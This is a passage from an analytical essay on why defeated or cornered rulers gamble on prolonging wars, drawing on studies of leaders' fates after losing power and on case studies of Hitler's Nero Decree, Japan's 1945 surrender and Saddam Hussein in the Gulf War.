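With C at 9, backing down is as bad for the ruler as the disaster. Even if he knows the odds exactly and expects to lose, holding firm is still his best chance of staying alive. A stronger wish to live does not make him more careful, because it raises C and L together.

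When C is 4, a poor chance of victory lowers the break-even risk from 50 per cent to 23. A ruler who would lose much, but not everything, by backing down therefore still has reason to give up a hopeless fight. He stops caring whether the gamble is hopeless only when C is close to L.

These figures count only what happens to the ruler. If he cared about everyone's losses, so that L was 999 as in the earlier example, raising C from 0 to 9 would lift his break-even risk from 0.1 per cent to only 1 per cent. Being cornered therefore makes a ruler far more dangerous if he cares only about himself.

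### What happens to rulers who lose office?

The usual size of C depends on what happens to rulers after they lose power. Goemans (2008), in *Which Way Out?*, collected data on 2,130 leaders in 164 countries who held power between 1919 and 2003. He called a removal regular if it followed the country's rules or conventions, such as an election loss, a term limit or retirement. Irregular removals broke those rules, usually through force or the threat of it, such as coups, revolts and assassinations. Foreign forces carried out 43 of the irregular removals. He also recorded the worst thing that happened to each leader within a year of leaving office.

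About 8 per cent of the leaders who left office in a regular way suffered exile, prison or death within a year. Among those who left irregularly, 80 per cent did: 41 per cent went into exile, 22 per cent were imprisoned and 18 per cent were killed (figures are rounded). The one-year limit excludes punishments for things a leader did after leaving office, but it also excludes delayed punishments for things done in office. Augusto Pinochet, the former dictator of Chile, gave up the presidency in 1990, for example, but British police did not arrest him until 1998.

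We can use these figures to estimate C roughly. Suppose, for illustration, that a ruler's loss is 9 for death, 5 for prison, 2 for exile, and 1 for losing office without further punishment. The average loss from an irregular removal is then about 3.7, which gives a break-even risk of 47 per cent if holding firm always wins when no disaster occurs. For a regular removal, the break-even risk would be at most 26 per cent, even if every leader in the punished 8 per cent had died. A ruler who expects an ordinary coup thus has reason to take very large risks, but not unlimited ones. More than four in five leaders removed by force were still alive a year later, and most of the survivors were not in prison.

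Goemans also tested whether war changes how leaders lose power, by estimating the risks of regular and irregular removal separately. Defeat in a war or an international crisis raised the risk of irregular removal but had no clear effect on regular removal. He suggests that plotters act while a defeated leader is weak, before any election can remove him. Victory gave surprisingly weak and uncertain protection, and draws made no clear difference. A losing ruler may therefore be able to save himself by holding out for a draw.

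### Do endangered rulers fight longer?

If fear of punishment drives rulers to gamble, those who expect punishment even after a small defeat should be the least willing to settle. In *Fighting for Survival*, Goemans (2000) tested this by comparing democracies, dictatorships and mixed regimes, which share power among several groups but exclude much of the population. He found that only leaders of mixed regimes were likely to lose power and be exiled, imprisoned or killed whether their defeat was moderate or disastrous. A disastrous defeat could be little worse for them than a moderate one, so they had little reason to accept moderate terms. Wars in which a mixed regime was losing lasted longer than others and killed more soldiers on both sides.

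The usual explanation is that a dictator can often suppress his opponents after a modest defeat, while a democratic leader can lose an election and retire safely. The head of a mixed regime has too many rivals to suppress and cannot retire safely. Goemans argues that this is why German and Russian leaders kept fighting the First World War after they realised they were losing. Both monarchs lost their thrones. The Bolsheviks shot Tsar Nicholas II in 1918. Kaiser Wilhelm II escaped to the Netherlands, which refused to hand him over for trial, and he died there in 1941.

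In 2010, Alexandre Debs and Goemans published a model of how wars begin, based on the same reasoning. In their model, a leader will concede more to avoid war if the war's outcome has less effect on his hold on office, and if losing office is less dangerous for him. They found that the model correctly predicted which types of non-democratic government were more often involved in wars. The model may also explain why democracies rarely fight each other, since leaders on both sides are more willing to make concessions.

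Chiozza and Goemans (2011) argue in *Leaders and International Conflict* that leaders who fear violent removal are more likely to start international conflicts, while those who expect to leave office normally have more to lose from fighting. A war can help an endangered ruler even before anyone wins it, because he can send disloyal officers to the front or accuse his rivals of treason.

Idi Amin, the dictator of Uganda, seems to have gone to war in 1978 to protect his hold on power. After he moved against his own vice-president, two elite regiments revolted. Loyal troops crushed the revolt, and his army invaded Tanzania in pursuit of the survivors who had fled there. Milton Obote, the president Amin had overthrown, called the invasion a "desperate measure" to save Amin from his failed plots against his own army. Obote was Amin's enemy, but there was also physical evidence. When Tanzanian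 troops retook the area, they found the bodies of 120 Ugandan soldiers in a place where no Tanzanian troops had been. Their commanders concluded that Amin's men had executed mutineers and left the bodies there to look like battle casualties.

Amin lost the war and fled to Libya in 1979 as Tanzanian troops and Ugandan exiles marched on his capital. He then settled in Saudi Arabia. He had gambled to save his rule, but he did not fight to the death once he had somewhere to go.

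Researchers disagree about which rulers face the greatest danger after a defeat. According to *War outcomes and leader tenure*, an article in *World Politics*, some scholars think war results matter most to democratic leaders, while others think autocrats are more likely to be punished or rewarded. The article argues that both camps have neglected whether people blame the leader for taking the country into the war. Prorok, in a dissertation on civil wars, argues that leaders held responsible for a war have more reason to prolong it and less to make concessions. A successor who inherits the war can blame someone else. If so, replacing a leader may sometimes be an easier way to end a war than changing the leader's mind.

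Researchers could not assign danger to rulers at random in any of these studies, so it is hard to separate cause from effect. An insecure ruler may start a war because he already expects a coup, lose the war, and then fall in a coup that would have happened anyway. Goemans recognises this possibility in his 2008 paper but does not model it. Long wars may also endanger rulers, so causation could run in both directions. The evidence makes it fairly likely that fear of punishment prolongs some wars, but it does not establish by how much.

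### Do people take more risk to avoid a loss?

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, suggests that a losing ruler may gamble even when a cool calculation would favor stopping. According to the theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, often what they have now, and they take risks more readily when facing losses.

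In one of their experiments, people chose between a certain gain of 3,000 and an 80 per cent chance of gaining 4,000. Eighty per cent took the certain gain. When the choice was between a certain loss of 3,000 and an 80 per cent chance of losing 4,000, 92 per cent gambled, although gambling meant an average loss of 3,200. Similarly, a ruler who still thinks of a lost province as his may find it unbearable to make peace without it, and continue a war in which he will probably lose more.

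But the theory also predicts that people will often accept a small certain loss to avoid a slight chance of a much larger one. When Kahneman and Tversky offered a choice between a certain loss of 5 and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 5,000, 83 per cent took the certain loss. People tend to give small chances of a terrible outcome too much weight, which is one reason they buy insurance. Brinkmanship often involves this kind of risk, so a leader facing a small chance of nuclear war might be more cautious than the formula implies. The theory gives more reason to worry about a ruler who already thinks disaster is likely and sees a slim chance of escaping it.

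The experiments behind prospect theory used imaginary sums of money, and people who reach supreme power may handle risk differently from people who volunteer for studies. A ruler's reference point is also hard to know except by guessing from what he later did. In 1962, Khrushchev accepted the loss of his missiles in Cuba instead of gambling to keep them. If he already counted the missiles as his, that looks like evidence against the theory. If he was comparing the settlement with an American invasion, the promise not to invade was a gain and his caution fits the theory. Goemans and Fey's model also predicts that losing leaders will gamble, but without any psychological assumption, so observing the gamble does not show which explanation is right.

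### When the losing side has nuclear weapons

The American political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press have argued that a nuclear-armed government losing a conventional war to a much stronger enemy may have good reason to use nuclear weapons. It would try to frighten the enemy into stopping before its own army collapsed, perhaps by striking a military base and threatening worse. NATO planned something similar in the Cold War, when it feared that Soviet forces would overrun Western Europe. Waiting is also dangerous for a dictator who expects the victors to imprison or kill him.

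The stronger side may unintentionally make this worse. Lieber and Press point out that American forces usually begin a war by attacking radars, communications and command posts, which makes the rest of the war safer for American pilots. A ruler in a bunker who can no longer reach his generals may see these attacks as a decapitation strike, or as the start of an effort to destroy his nuclear weapons, and may decide to use those weapons while he still can.

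No war has tested this argument, because no enemy has come close to overthrowing the government of a nuclear-armed state. The United States lost in Vietnam and the Soviet Union failed in Afghanistan without using nuclear weapons, but neither enemy could threaten the leaders in Washington or Moscow. In 2022 the United States estimated, by similar reasoning, that Putin might use nuclear weapons if his lines in Ukraine collapsed, but he avoided that collapse.

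The data on leaders' fates come almost entirely from conventional conflicts and may not apply to a nuclear war. Punishment in conventional conflicts is limited. A ruler who expects prison after losing 100,000 soldiers may expect the same sentence after losing 200,000, so he can prolong the war without adding much to his punishment. A nuclear war could kill a ruler who would otherwise have lived, so for most of the rulers in Goemans's data L would have been well above C. It could also destroy the countries to which defeated rulers escape. Saudi Arabia was a comfortable refuge for Amin partly because his war had not touched it.

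However, a losing ruler could launch a single nuclear strike instead of a general nuclear war, hoping that the enemy will stop. If he thinks the strike has a 30 per cent chance of leading to general war and will otherwise bring him victory, it is worth the risk to him once C is above 2, using the same values for B and L. By the rough estimate above, C is higher than that for an average irregular removal.

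### What does a safe exit do?

Offering exile may be the surest way to make a cornered ruler less dangerous. His opponents can promise to leave him alone if he steps down, but once they control the army and the courts, nothing stops them from breaking that promise. In exile he is out of their reach, so he doesn't have to rely on it. In the example, if a ruler expects comfortable exile instead of death, C falls from 9 to 2 and his break-even risk falls from 100 per cent to 30 per cent.

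Rulers have often accepted such offers of exile. When mass protests threatened Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines in 1986, he called the White House, and an American air force plane took him to Hawaii. Jean-Claude Duvalier of Haiti went to the French Riviera the same year. Both men kept their freedom, and their opponents took power without fighting their way into the palace.

The political scientist Daniel Krcmaric thinks that international prosecution has since closed off exile for many rulers. In 1998 governments agreed to create the International Criminal Court, which can try individuals for war crimes, crimes against humanity and genocide. In the same year, one country arrested another's former leader, Pinochet, for such crimes for the first time. Krcmaric (2018) found in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* that before then, leaders who had presided over atrocities went into exile at almost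 the same rate as those who had not. Since then they have been about six times less likely to flee abroad.

An early conference draft, Krcmaric's *The Price of Justice* (2014), compared leaders year by year from 1960 to 2010. It classed a leader as culpable once his government's forces had deliberately killed at least 1,000 civilians in a sustained campaign. Krcmaric controlled for differences in fighting, revolts, democracy and closeness to the West. Without choosing a date in advance, he searched for the sharpest change in culpable leaders' rate of exile and found it in 1997, the year before Pinochet's arrest. Among civil wars that began after 1998, those fought by culpable leaders were about half as likely to end at any given time as those fought by other leaders.

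Exile is rare, so the sixfold difference probably rests on a small number of cases. The end of the Cold War might also explain the difference, since superpowers then had less reason to rescue their old clients. Krcmaric checked this by looking only at 1989 to 1997 and found no difference between culpable leaders and others. But such a short period contains few exiles, so the check could easily have missed a modest difference.

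Other scholars doubt that courts prolong wars. Michael Gilligan concluded from a 2006 model that the International Criminal Court would not keep murderous rulers in power, because countries would refuse asylum only to those who would give themselves up anyway. Krcmaric replies that this assumes a country can shelter a wanted ruler without consequences for itself. The case of Charles Taylor supports Krcmaric. Taylor gave up the presidency of Liberia in 2003 in return for exile in Nigeria, whose president publicly promised not to hand him over. Human rights groups and Western governments then pressed Nigeria to surrender him, and President George W. Bush refused to meet Nigeria's president until Taylor was in custody. Nigeria gave way in 2006, and an international court later sentenced Taylor to fifty years in prison.

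In 2011 several countries offered refuge to Muammar Gaddafi, the ruler of Libya, during the uprising against him. The International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for his arrest, and Western governments wanted him to stand trial. He fought on until rebels killed him. The political scientist Daniel Krcmaric contrasts him with Zine El Abidine Ben Ali of Tunisia, who had used less force against protesters and fled that January. Nobody knows whether Gaddafi was thinking of Charles Taylor, the former Liberian president who went into exile and was later handed over for trial, or whether he would have left if the offers had been safer. Pride or a belief that he could still win would also explain his choice.

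Exile remains possible for rulers with a powerful protector. In *Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice* (2018), Krcmaric listed Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, among the brutal rulers who preferred to cling to power. Assad fled to Moscow in December 2024 as rebels took Damascus. His forces had killed far more than 1,000 civilians, but the Russian government was unlikely to hand him over under Western pressure. Putin, who has been under an International Criminal Court warrant since 2023, has far fewer places of refuge than Assad had, because no other state could protect him as Russia protected Assad.

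A safe exit denies victims the chance of a trial. It may also lead to more victims, because rulers have less reason not to kill thousands of people if they know they can retire safely afterwards. Krcmaric (2015), in *The Justice Dilemma*, found that leaders were about five times less likely to commit mass atrocities after 1998 than before, which he attributes to their wish to keep exile available. Much else changed when the Cold War ended, so the threat of prosecution probably explains only part of the decline. Still, any assessment of international justice should weigh the massacres it may have prevented as well as the longer wars.

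If the ruler has nuclear weapons, avoiding a serious risk of nuclear war matters far more than punishing one guilty man, and a government that refused on principle to let him go free would be risking other people's lives. But if governments offered impunity only to rulers who could threaten catastrophe, other rulers would have a new reason to want nuclear weapons. The ruler would also have to believe the offer, and any ruler who remembers what happened to Taylor has reason to doubt it.

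## What have Hitler and other defeated rulers done at the end?

In March 1945 no government would have offered Adolf Hitler refuge. The Allies demanded unconditional surrender and had promised to punish the leading Nazis, so surrender would very probably have led to his death. Backing down was therefore about as bad for him as any disaster, which means C was close to L in the break-even formula.

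He also had almost no chance of winning. On 7 March American troops captured an intact bridge over the Rhine at Remagen, and on 16 March Germany's last offensive collapsed in Hungary, according to the National WWII Museum's *Sealing the Third Reich's Downfall*. Two days later Albert Speer, the minister of armaments, gave Hitler a memorandum predicting that the economy would certainly collapse within four to eight weeks, after which the army could not go on fighting. Speer wrote that Germany's leaders now had a duty to leave the population the means to live, but Hitler issued the Nero Decree the next day.

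### What Hitler ordered

*Hitler’s “Scorched Earth” Decree (Nero Decree)*, from German History in Documents and Images, provides an English text of the decree. Hitler ordered the destruction of all military, transport, communications, industrial and supply installations in Germany, and of anything else the enemy might use "now or later" to continue the war. Army commanders were to destroy military installations, including transport and communications. The Gauleiters, who ran the Nazi Party's regions, and the commissioners for Reich defence were to destroy factories, supply installations and other valuable property, with help from the troops. Hitler declared any contrary order void.

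Hitler gave an entirely military reason, that Germany had to use every means to weaken the enemy and stop his advance. He wrote that it was a mistake to leave installations intact, or only temporarily disabled, in the hope of using them again after recapturing the territory, because the enemy would leave nothing but scorched earth when he retreated. He was answering an argument Speer had used since 1944. Speer had persuaded him to disable factories instead of blowing them up by arguing that the army would soon win them back.

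Other orders went further. Speer summarised them at his trial in June 1946, in testimony recorded in the Nuremberg Trials Project's *Transcript for IMT*, Harvard's record of the International Military Tribunal. The Gauleiters were to destroy waterworks, gasworks and stores of food and clothing. The army was to destroy every bridge, along with railways, ships and locomotives, to create a "traffic desert", in the words of one order. On 23 March Martin Bormann, who ran the party's central office, ordered the population near both fronts to move to the middle of the country, together with foreign workers and prisoners of war. Millions of people would have had to walk there, and nobody had arranged to feed them. Speer thought these orders would have caused an unimaginable famine, and he was probably right.

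A ruler who gambles for resurrection in the usual sense hopes for a last-minute rescue, so he needs his railways and arms factories. Hitler's order to destroy Germany's does not fit that pattern. Speer pointed this out to him, writing that he could no longer believe in success if Germany was destroying the foundations of its own life.

### What Speer said about Hitler's motive

Speer made that appeal in a letter dated 29 March, which is also the main evidence that Hitler had a motive other than slowing the enemy. In it he recounted what Hitler had told him on the evening of 18 March, with the caveat "Unless I have misunderstood you". By Speer's account, Hitler said that if the war was lost, the nation would be lost too, and that there was no need to preserve even what people would require for a very primitive existence. Hitler said it was better to destroy these things, because the nation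 had proved the weaker one and the future belonged to "the stronger eastern nation", meaning the Soviet Union. He added that the survivors would be the less valuable people, because the good ones were dead.

Speer told the court that he wrote the letter under an ultimatum. Hitler had learned that Speer was telling Gauleiters the war was lost, and gave him 24 hours to take it back. When Speer returned, Hitler refused to accept the letter, and so never confirmed or denied Speer's version of what Hitler had said.

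The letter is better evidence than anything Speer said later, because he wrote it before the surrender and addressed it to Hitler, the one man who knew whether it was accurate. Making up the conversation would have been a foolish risk. But Speer already knew the war was lost, and he may have been thinking about who would read the letter afterwards. In the Nuremberg Trials Project's record of the next day's hearing, the American prosecutor, Robert Jackson, suggested that Hitler did not care whether Germany survived if he could not. Speer agreed, and said he would never have dared to make such an incredible statement without documents to prove it. The document he cited was his own letter, so the court still had only one witness to the conversation.

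Some evidence does not depend on that conversation. Speer testified that Hitler told a meeting of Gauleiters in the summer of 1944 that if the German people lost, they had been too weak and deserved to go under. Speer named a fellow defendant, Baldur von Schirach, as a witness. Hitler had said something similar in November 1941, while his armies were still advancing on Moscow, to the visiting foreign ministers of Denmark and Croatia, who had no reason to help Speer's defence. He told them that if the Germans ever stopped being strong enough to shed their blood for their existence, they deserved to perish and he would not weep for them.

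### Scorched earth or punishment?

*German History in Documents and Images* states as fact that Hitler claimed military necessity but intended to destroy the German population as punishment for its defeat. This goes further than the evidence. In Speer's account, Hitler said he no longer needed to consider the people's survival, which is indifference, and that it was better to destroy what they needed, which is closer to malice. But he did not say that he wanted them all dead. The historian Ulrich Schlie puts more weight on Hitler's fanaticism, his loss of touch with reality and his habit of equating his own fate with that of the German people (University of Bonn, *Prof. Dr. Ulrich Schlie on Hitler's "Nero Order" of 19 March 1945*, 2025). If so, Hitler may not have felt he was punishing anyone, because he may have been unable to imagine a Germany without himself.

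Some evidence also supports the military explanation. German troops had already devastated large parts of the Soviet Union and northern Norway as they retreated, without any wish to punish Germans. When Speer and others argued that factories should keep producing weapons until the last moment, Hitler accepted changes to the decree. If he had cared only about punishing the population, this argument should not have persuaded him.

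Hitler's political testament is also hard to reconcile with a plan to annihilate the Germans. He dictated it on 29 April, the day before he killed himself, appointing a new government under Admiral Karl Dönitz and urging Germans to keep fighting. He must have expected some Germans to survive if he was leaving them instructions. In a 1977 affidavit, reproduced in the Jewish Virtual Library's *The Nuremberg Trials*, Speer nevertheless took the testament's last sentence, a demand for continued hatred of the Jews, as a sign that the German people had meant nothing to Hitler.

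Both motives were probably present. A retreating army has a military reason to blow up a bridge, but much less reason to burn food stores and drive millions of civilians onto the roads in the last weeks of a lost war. A ruler who still valued those civilians' lives would have destroyed only the bridges. Once defeated, Hitler seems to have lost his reason for such restraint, though he may not have developed a wish to kill Germans.

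### Which of Speer's claims do historians reject?

Speer could have been sentenced to death at his trial, so he had a strong motive to present himself as the man who had saved Germany from Hitler. The court convicted him, mainly for his use of slave labour, and sentenced him to twenty years in prison. Historians have since rejected several parts of his story.

- He testified that in February 1945 he had planned to kill Hitler by putting poison gas into the ventilation system of his bunker. He said he gave up after finding a new chimney, four metres high, around the air intake. One of his officials stated in writing that Speer had asked him for gas, but the historian Martin Kitchen regards the plot as an invention.
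- He claimed to have realised early on that the war was lost, and to have worked from then on to keep civilians alive. In fact he told the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, in January 1945 that arms production could continue for at least a year. The historians Ian Kershaw and Adam Tooze conclude that he was trying to prolong the war. Schwendemann (2003), in *Drastic Measures to Defend the Reich at the Oder and the Rhine*, drew attention to a forgotten memorandum, also dated 18 March, in which Speer urged a stand on those two rivers.
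- In his memoirs he described confessing to Hitler in the bunker in April that he had disobeyed the decree. The historian Richard Evans calls this "pure invention".
- He denied knowing about the murder of the Jews. In a private letter of 1971 he admitted that he had been in the room in October 1943 when Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, announced that all Jews would be killed.

Speer's letter to Hitler of 29 March also contradicts his testimony, so he lied in at least one of them. He wrote that until 18 March he had believed "with all my heart" in a successful end to the war, but he told the court that by February he had thought the war so completely lost that he wanted to kill Hitler.

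The text of the decree survives, as do two amending orders with handwritten corrections by both Hitler and Speer. Historians accept that Speer obstructed the destruction of industry, but they disagree with his account of why he did it and how much depended on him.

### Why was so little of the decree carried out?

By his own account, Speer began obstructing the demolitions before Hitler issued the decree. In February he stopped the production and supply of industrial explosives, so that little would be left for blowing up mines and factories. In late March he ordered that explosives in the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, be thrown down the mine shafts. He also issued submachine guns to the most important plants to defend them against demolition squads. He travelled to the threatened areas to argue with army commanders and local officials, and said that a senior man in Bormann's office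 had held up the evacuation orders.

At the end of March, Speer talked Hitler into putting him back in charge of demolitions by promising that Hitler could rely on him. The order of 30 March left the decree formally in force but required factories to keep producing until the enemy was close, allowed officials to disable most plants instead of destroying them, and gave that work to Speer's ministry. An order of 7 April made a similar change for transport and communications. The army still had to destroy bridges that mattered to military operations, with severe penalties for officers who left them standing, but it could spare or merely disable much of the rest.

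Speer used these powers to reissue his old instructions for protecting industry. He was supposed to show them to Hitler but did not. On 5 April he sent six orders to preserve important railway lines, in the name of a general at the High Command. He had no authority to do this, but he told the court that in the muddle such orders would at least cause confusion.

The National WWII Museum thinks Hitler realised that Speer would almost certainly obstruct the decree to destroy Germany's infrastructure, but gave way anyway. It quotes Kershaw's view that the failure to carry out the decree was the first obvious sign that Hitler's authority was beginning to wane. Only weeks earlier, he had still been able to frighten people. After the loss of the bridge at Remagen, a special court martial condemned five officers and had four of them shot. Speer, who remembered the number as eight, said the executions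 made it extremely difficult to disobey orders to blow up bridges, but nobody made a similar example of the people who left factories standing.

Speer undercut his own legend by telling the court that this work had not been especially dangerous. After January 1945, he said, officials could carry out any reasonable measure against official policy, because reasonable men were glad when somebody else took responsibility. If so, much of the credit belongs to people other than Speer. Factory managers wanted to keep their factories after the war, and a mayor who expected to be living under American occupation within days had little reason to destroy the waterworks. The German official history by Echternkamp, Kunz and colleagues (2008), *Der Zusammenbruch des Deutschen Reiches 1945*, covers industry's preparations for the end of the war, including preserving infrastructure and core staff, before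 it discusses Speer. One heading puts the word "saviour" in quotation marks and adds a question mark, and another links his fight against the decree to the struggle to succeed Hitler.

There was also very little time to carry out the decree. The first amendment came after only eleven days, during which American and British armies crossed the Rhine in strength. They surrounded the Ruhr on 1 April. Destroying a modern industrial region takes a lot of explosives, transport and skilled labour, and Germany was short of all three. Speer estimated that the railways and other transport could carry only 20 to 50 per cent of their normal traffic.

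### What the Germans destroyed anyway

The army went on blowing up bridges. Speer told the court that the results were visible throughout Germany, Austria and Poland, and he blamed many of Germany's post-war difficulties on the loss of bridges, locomotives, trucks and ships. He said a bridge demolished by engineers is much harder to repair than one bombed from the air. But the decree did not cause all of this damage. German troops had blown up the Rhine bridge at Bonn on 8 March, eleven days before Hitler signed it, and any retreating army would probably have done the same.

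Hitler's refusal to surrender did far more harm than the decree. More than a million German soldiers died between January and May 1945, as did Allied soldiers and civilians on all sides. In the same months, guards marched concentration camp prisoners away from the advancing armies, and probably at least 250,000 prisoners died. At his trial, Speer said much more about Hitler's betrayal of the Germans than about these prisoners.

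General Alfred Jodl, Hitler's closest military adviser, said a few days after the surrender that Hitler had realised from the beginning of 1942 that victory was out of reach, Echternkamp and colleagues report. Even if Jodl was right, Hitler still had a reason to gamble, because he hoped that the Western Allies would fall out with the Soviet Union, which might have given him a draw. Ordinary soldiers had hopes too. Speer said that when he visited about forty divisions from the summer of 1944 onwards, he found troops waiting for a miracle weapon that would win the war, and that many Germans died because they believed in it.

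### The nerve agents Hitler did not use

Germany did have one type of weapon that the Allies lacked, nerve agents, which disrupt the signals between nerves and muscles so that victims convulse and suffocate, often within minutes. Chemists at the company IG Farben had discovered the first two, tabun in 1936 and sarin in 1938. By early 1945 a plant at Dyhernfurth, on the Oder, had produced about 12,000 tonnes of tabun. The Allies did not know that Germany had nerve agents.

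Hitler never used nerve agents in battle. He seems to have feared retaliation in the middle of the war. In May 1943 he asked Otto Ambros, IG Farben's expert on poison gas, what the Allies had. Ambros replied that they could probably make nerve agents too, since much of the chemistry had appeared in scientific journals. He was wrong about Allied production, but Britain and the United States did have large stocks of mustard gas and the aircraft to drop it on German cities. Winston Churchill had publicly threatened to do so if Germany gassed Soviet troops. Ambros told the story of the meeting after the war, when he had good reason to want credit for restraining Hitler.

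Some writers suggest that Hitler disliked poison gas because an attack in 1918 had temporarily blinded him. But his government murdered millions of people, most of them Jews, in gas chambers and gas vans, so he clearly had no moral objection to using it.

By 1945 Hitler was ordering the destruction of German cities' waterworks, so fear of retaliation against those cities should have restrained him much less. Some of the men around him wanted a more ruthless war. According to the Nuremberg Trials Project's record, Speer testified that Goebbels had pressed Hitler in February to withdraw from the Geneva Convention, which protected prisoners of war, and that Hitler had agreed until the military leaders resisted. Speer had heard this second-hand from Goebbels's deputy, but other records also show that Dönitz and Jodl advised against withdrawing. Speer also told the court that all sensible army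 officers thought using gas would be insane, because the Allies controlled the air and German cities had no protection.

Germany was also losing the means to use its nerve agents. Its air force had little fuel, and Soviet troops reached the area around the Dyhernfurth tabun plant early in 1945. In February German soldiers fought their way back to the plant to dispose of the remaining tabun so that the Soviet Union would not get it.

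A lack of aircraft can explain why Hitler did not gas London in 1945, but not why he didn't order his artillery to fire tabun shells at the Red Army. Using the shells on German soil would have endangered his own troops, who had poor protection, and he may still have listened to his generals on technical questions like this. Nobody knows which consideration mattered most. Still, he had thousands of tonnes of nerve agent during the months when he had least to lose, and he left it in storage. That needs explaining if he simply wanted as many people as possible to die with him.

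### Japan's last stand and surrender

Japan's leaders also planned to fight on after they had lost. By the summer of 1945 American submarines and mines had cut off most of the country's imports, and bombers had burned many of its cities. In June the government formally resolved to fight to the end. The army expected the Americans to land on the southern island of Kyushu. Under a plan called Ketsu-Go ("decisive operation"), it prepared to meet them with thousands of suicide aircraft, explosive motor boats and civilians, some armed with bamboo spears. Government propagandists spoke of a hundred million people dying together.

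Most of the Japanese planners hoped to kill so many Americans on the beaches that the United States would offer better terms than unconditional surrender. They did not want national suicide, but they were practicing brinkmanship in a war they had already lost, and an invasion would have killed an enormous number of Japanese.

The United States destroyed Hiroshima with an atomic bomb on 6 August. Two days later the Soviet Union declared war on Japan, and on the 9th it invaded Japanese-held Manchuria while the Americans bombed Nagasaki. The six men who directed the war still could not agree on terms for surrender. The prime minister, the foreign minister and the navy minister would accept the Allied terms if the emperor kept his position. The war minister, General Korechika Anami, and the two chiefs of staff wanted three more conditions: little or no occupation, the right to disarm their own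 forces, and the right to try their own war criminals.

The last of these conditions would have protected Japanese leaders, including the men who asked for it, from an Allied court. That fits the finding that leaders who expect punishment are less willing to settle. But the foreign minister, Shigenori Togo, faced the same danger and still argued for peace. An Allied tribunal later sent him to prison, and he died while serving his sentence.

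That night the prime minister took the highly unusual step of asking Emperor Hirohito to settle the argument, and Hirohito chose surrender. The American reply left his future vague, putting his authority under the Allied commander's and leaving Japan's eventual form of government to its people. The military leaders objected, and on 14 August Hirohito had to overrule them again. That night a group of officers tried to stop the surrender. They murdered the general commanding the Imperial Guards, occupied the palace and searched for the recording of the emperor's announcement, but did not find it. Anami had opposed the surrender but refused to back the coup, and he killed himself in the morning. Radio stations broadcast the recording at noon.

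Historians disagree about which shock mattered more. Tsuyoshi Hasegawa emphasises the Soviet attack, because it ended any hope that Moscow would help Japan negotiate, while Sadao Asada and Richard Frank give more weight to the atomic bombs. Hirohito's own position matters at least as much in explaining what restrained him. He could reasonably hope to survive a surrender and even keep his throne, while an invasion or a revolution might have destroyed the monarchy. In an account he dictated in 1946, he said he had feared that an invading army would seize the sacred objects that represented the imperial line. He also spoke of saving his people, and according to men who heard him on 14 August, he said that it did not matter what happened to him. By then surrender served both his own interests and his people's, so it is hard to tell which moved him. The Allies never tried him, and he remained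 emperor until he died in 1989.

Hirohito could surrender only because half of the war council had argued for it in front of him. Speer told the court that no group of leading men in Germany ever went to Hitler together to ask him to end the war. Some thought their job was to take orders, others called themselves experts and kept to their own field, and Hitler had frightened those closest to him until they had no will of their own.

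Japan also held biological weapons, which it had used in China. Long after the war, Japanese officers said that the navy had worked on a plan to attack the American west coast with plague. By their account, General Yoshijiro Umezu, the army chief of staff, vetoed it in March 1945 because he feared endless germ warfare. Umezu was one of the three men who held out for better surrender terms in August. If the officers' accounts are accurate, he refused to start an epidemic abroad even though he was willing to let huge numbers of his own people die in a last battle.

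### Saddam Hussein and the Gulf War

Saddam Hussein, the ruler of Iraq, invaded Kuwait in August 1990. An American-led coalition began bombing his forces in January 1991 and drove them out of Kuwait in a four-day ground war at the end of February. Saddam had used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran and Iraqi Kurds in the 1980s, killing thousands of people in the Kurdish town of Halabja in 1988 alone. He used neither weapon against the coalition, although his forces had both.

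Saddam Hussein did carry out another threat, to burn Kuwait's oil wells. Iraqi engineers had placed explosives on the wells months earlier, and they set more than 600 on fire, mostly as the army prepared to leave or retreated. The fires burned until November 1991. Iraqi forces also released millions of barrels of oil into the Persian Gulf. The smoke offered some cover from aircraft, and an oil slick might have hindered a landing from the sea, but spite probably explains more of the damage.

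Carl Sagan warned that smoke from Kuwait's oil fires might disrupt farming across much of Asia. The smoke did not rise high enough, and rain washed most of it out of the air. Saddam could not have been sure of that when his men lit the fires. Even so, he burned the wealth of a country he was losing, whereas Hitler ordered the destruction of Germany itself.

In a letter dated 5 January 1991, before the fighting began, President George H. W. Bush had warned Saddam that he and his country would pay "a terrible price" if he used chemical or biological weapons, supported terrorism or destroyed Kuwait's oil installations. Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, read the letter at a meeting in Geneva but refused to take it with him. Saddam burned the wells anyway, so the warning alone cannot explain why he held back his chemical weapons. He may have found the threat more believable for chemical weapons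 than for oil wells. The American secretary of state, James Baker, later wrote that he had deliberately left the impression that a chemical attack might bring nuclear retaliation, although Bush had privately decided against it. Aziz and other Iraqi officials said after the war that fear of a nuclear response had restrained them. They may have been trying to make an army that had collapsed in four days look better to foreigners, but their account is consistent with Baker's.

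Practical obstacles mattered too. The coalition had destroyed much of the Iraqi air force or driven it into Iran, its troops had protective suits, and it advanced so fast that Iraqi gunners would have struggled to aim at it. But Iraq fired dozens of missiles with conventional warheads at Israel and Saudi Arabia, and it had also built chemical and biological warheads for these missiles, so practical obstacles only partly explain why it didn't use them.

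Saddam was keeping those warheads for a worse emergency. In a meeting that January, he discussed using them against Saudi and Israeli cities, but only if he was forced to. American forces captured a recording of the meeting after they invaded Iraq in 2003. Iraqi officials later told United Nations inspectors that missile commanders had permission to fire if a nuclear attack on Baghdad cut them off from their leaders. The coalition never tested whether he would use them. Bush had gone to war to free Kuwait, and he stopped the ground war after a hundred hours without marching on Baghdad.

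Within days, large parts of Iraq rose against Saddam, and he came closer to losing power than he had during the war. American inspectors concluded in 2004 that his helicopters had dropped sarin bombs on rebels in southern Iraq in March 1991, with little effect. He had not used nerve agents on the coalition because he expected the United States to retaliate. The rebels could not retaliate in the same way and were a more immediate threat to his life, so he used sarin on them when he thought it might help him stay alive.

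In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq to overthrow Saddam Hussein. By then he had no usable stock of chemical weapons, because Iraq had given up or destroyed its stock in the 1990s. He went into hiding, American soldiers found him in a hole in the ground that December, and an Iraqi court had him hanged in 2006. We can't know whether he would have fired the warheads he had in 1991 if he had still had them.

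### Did the hope of survival restrain them?

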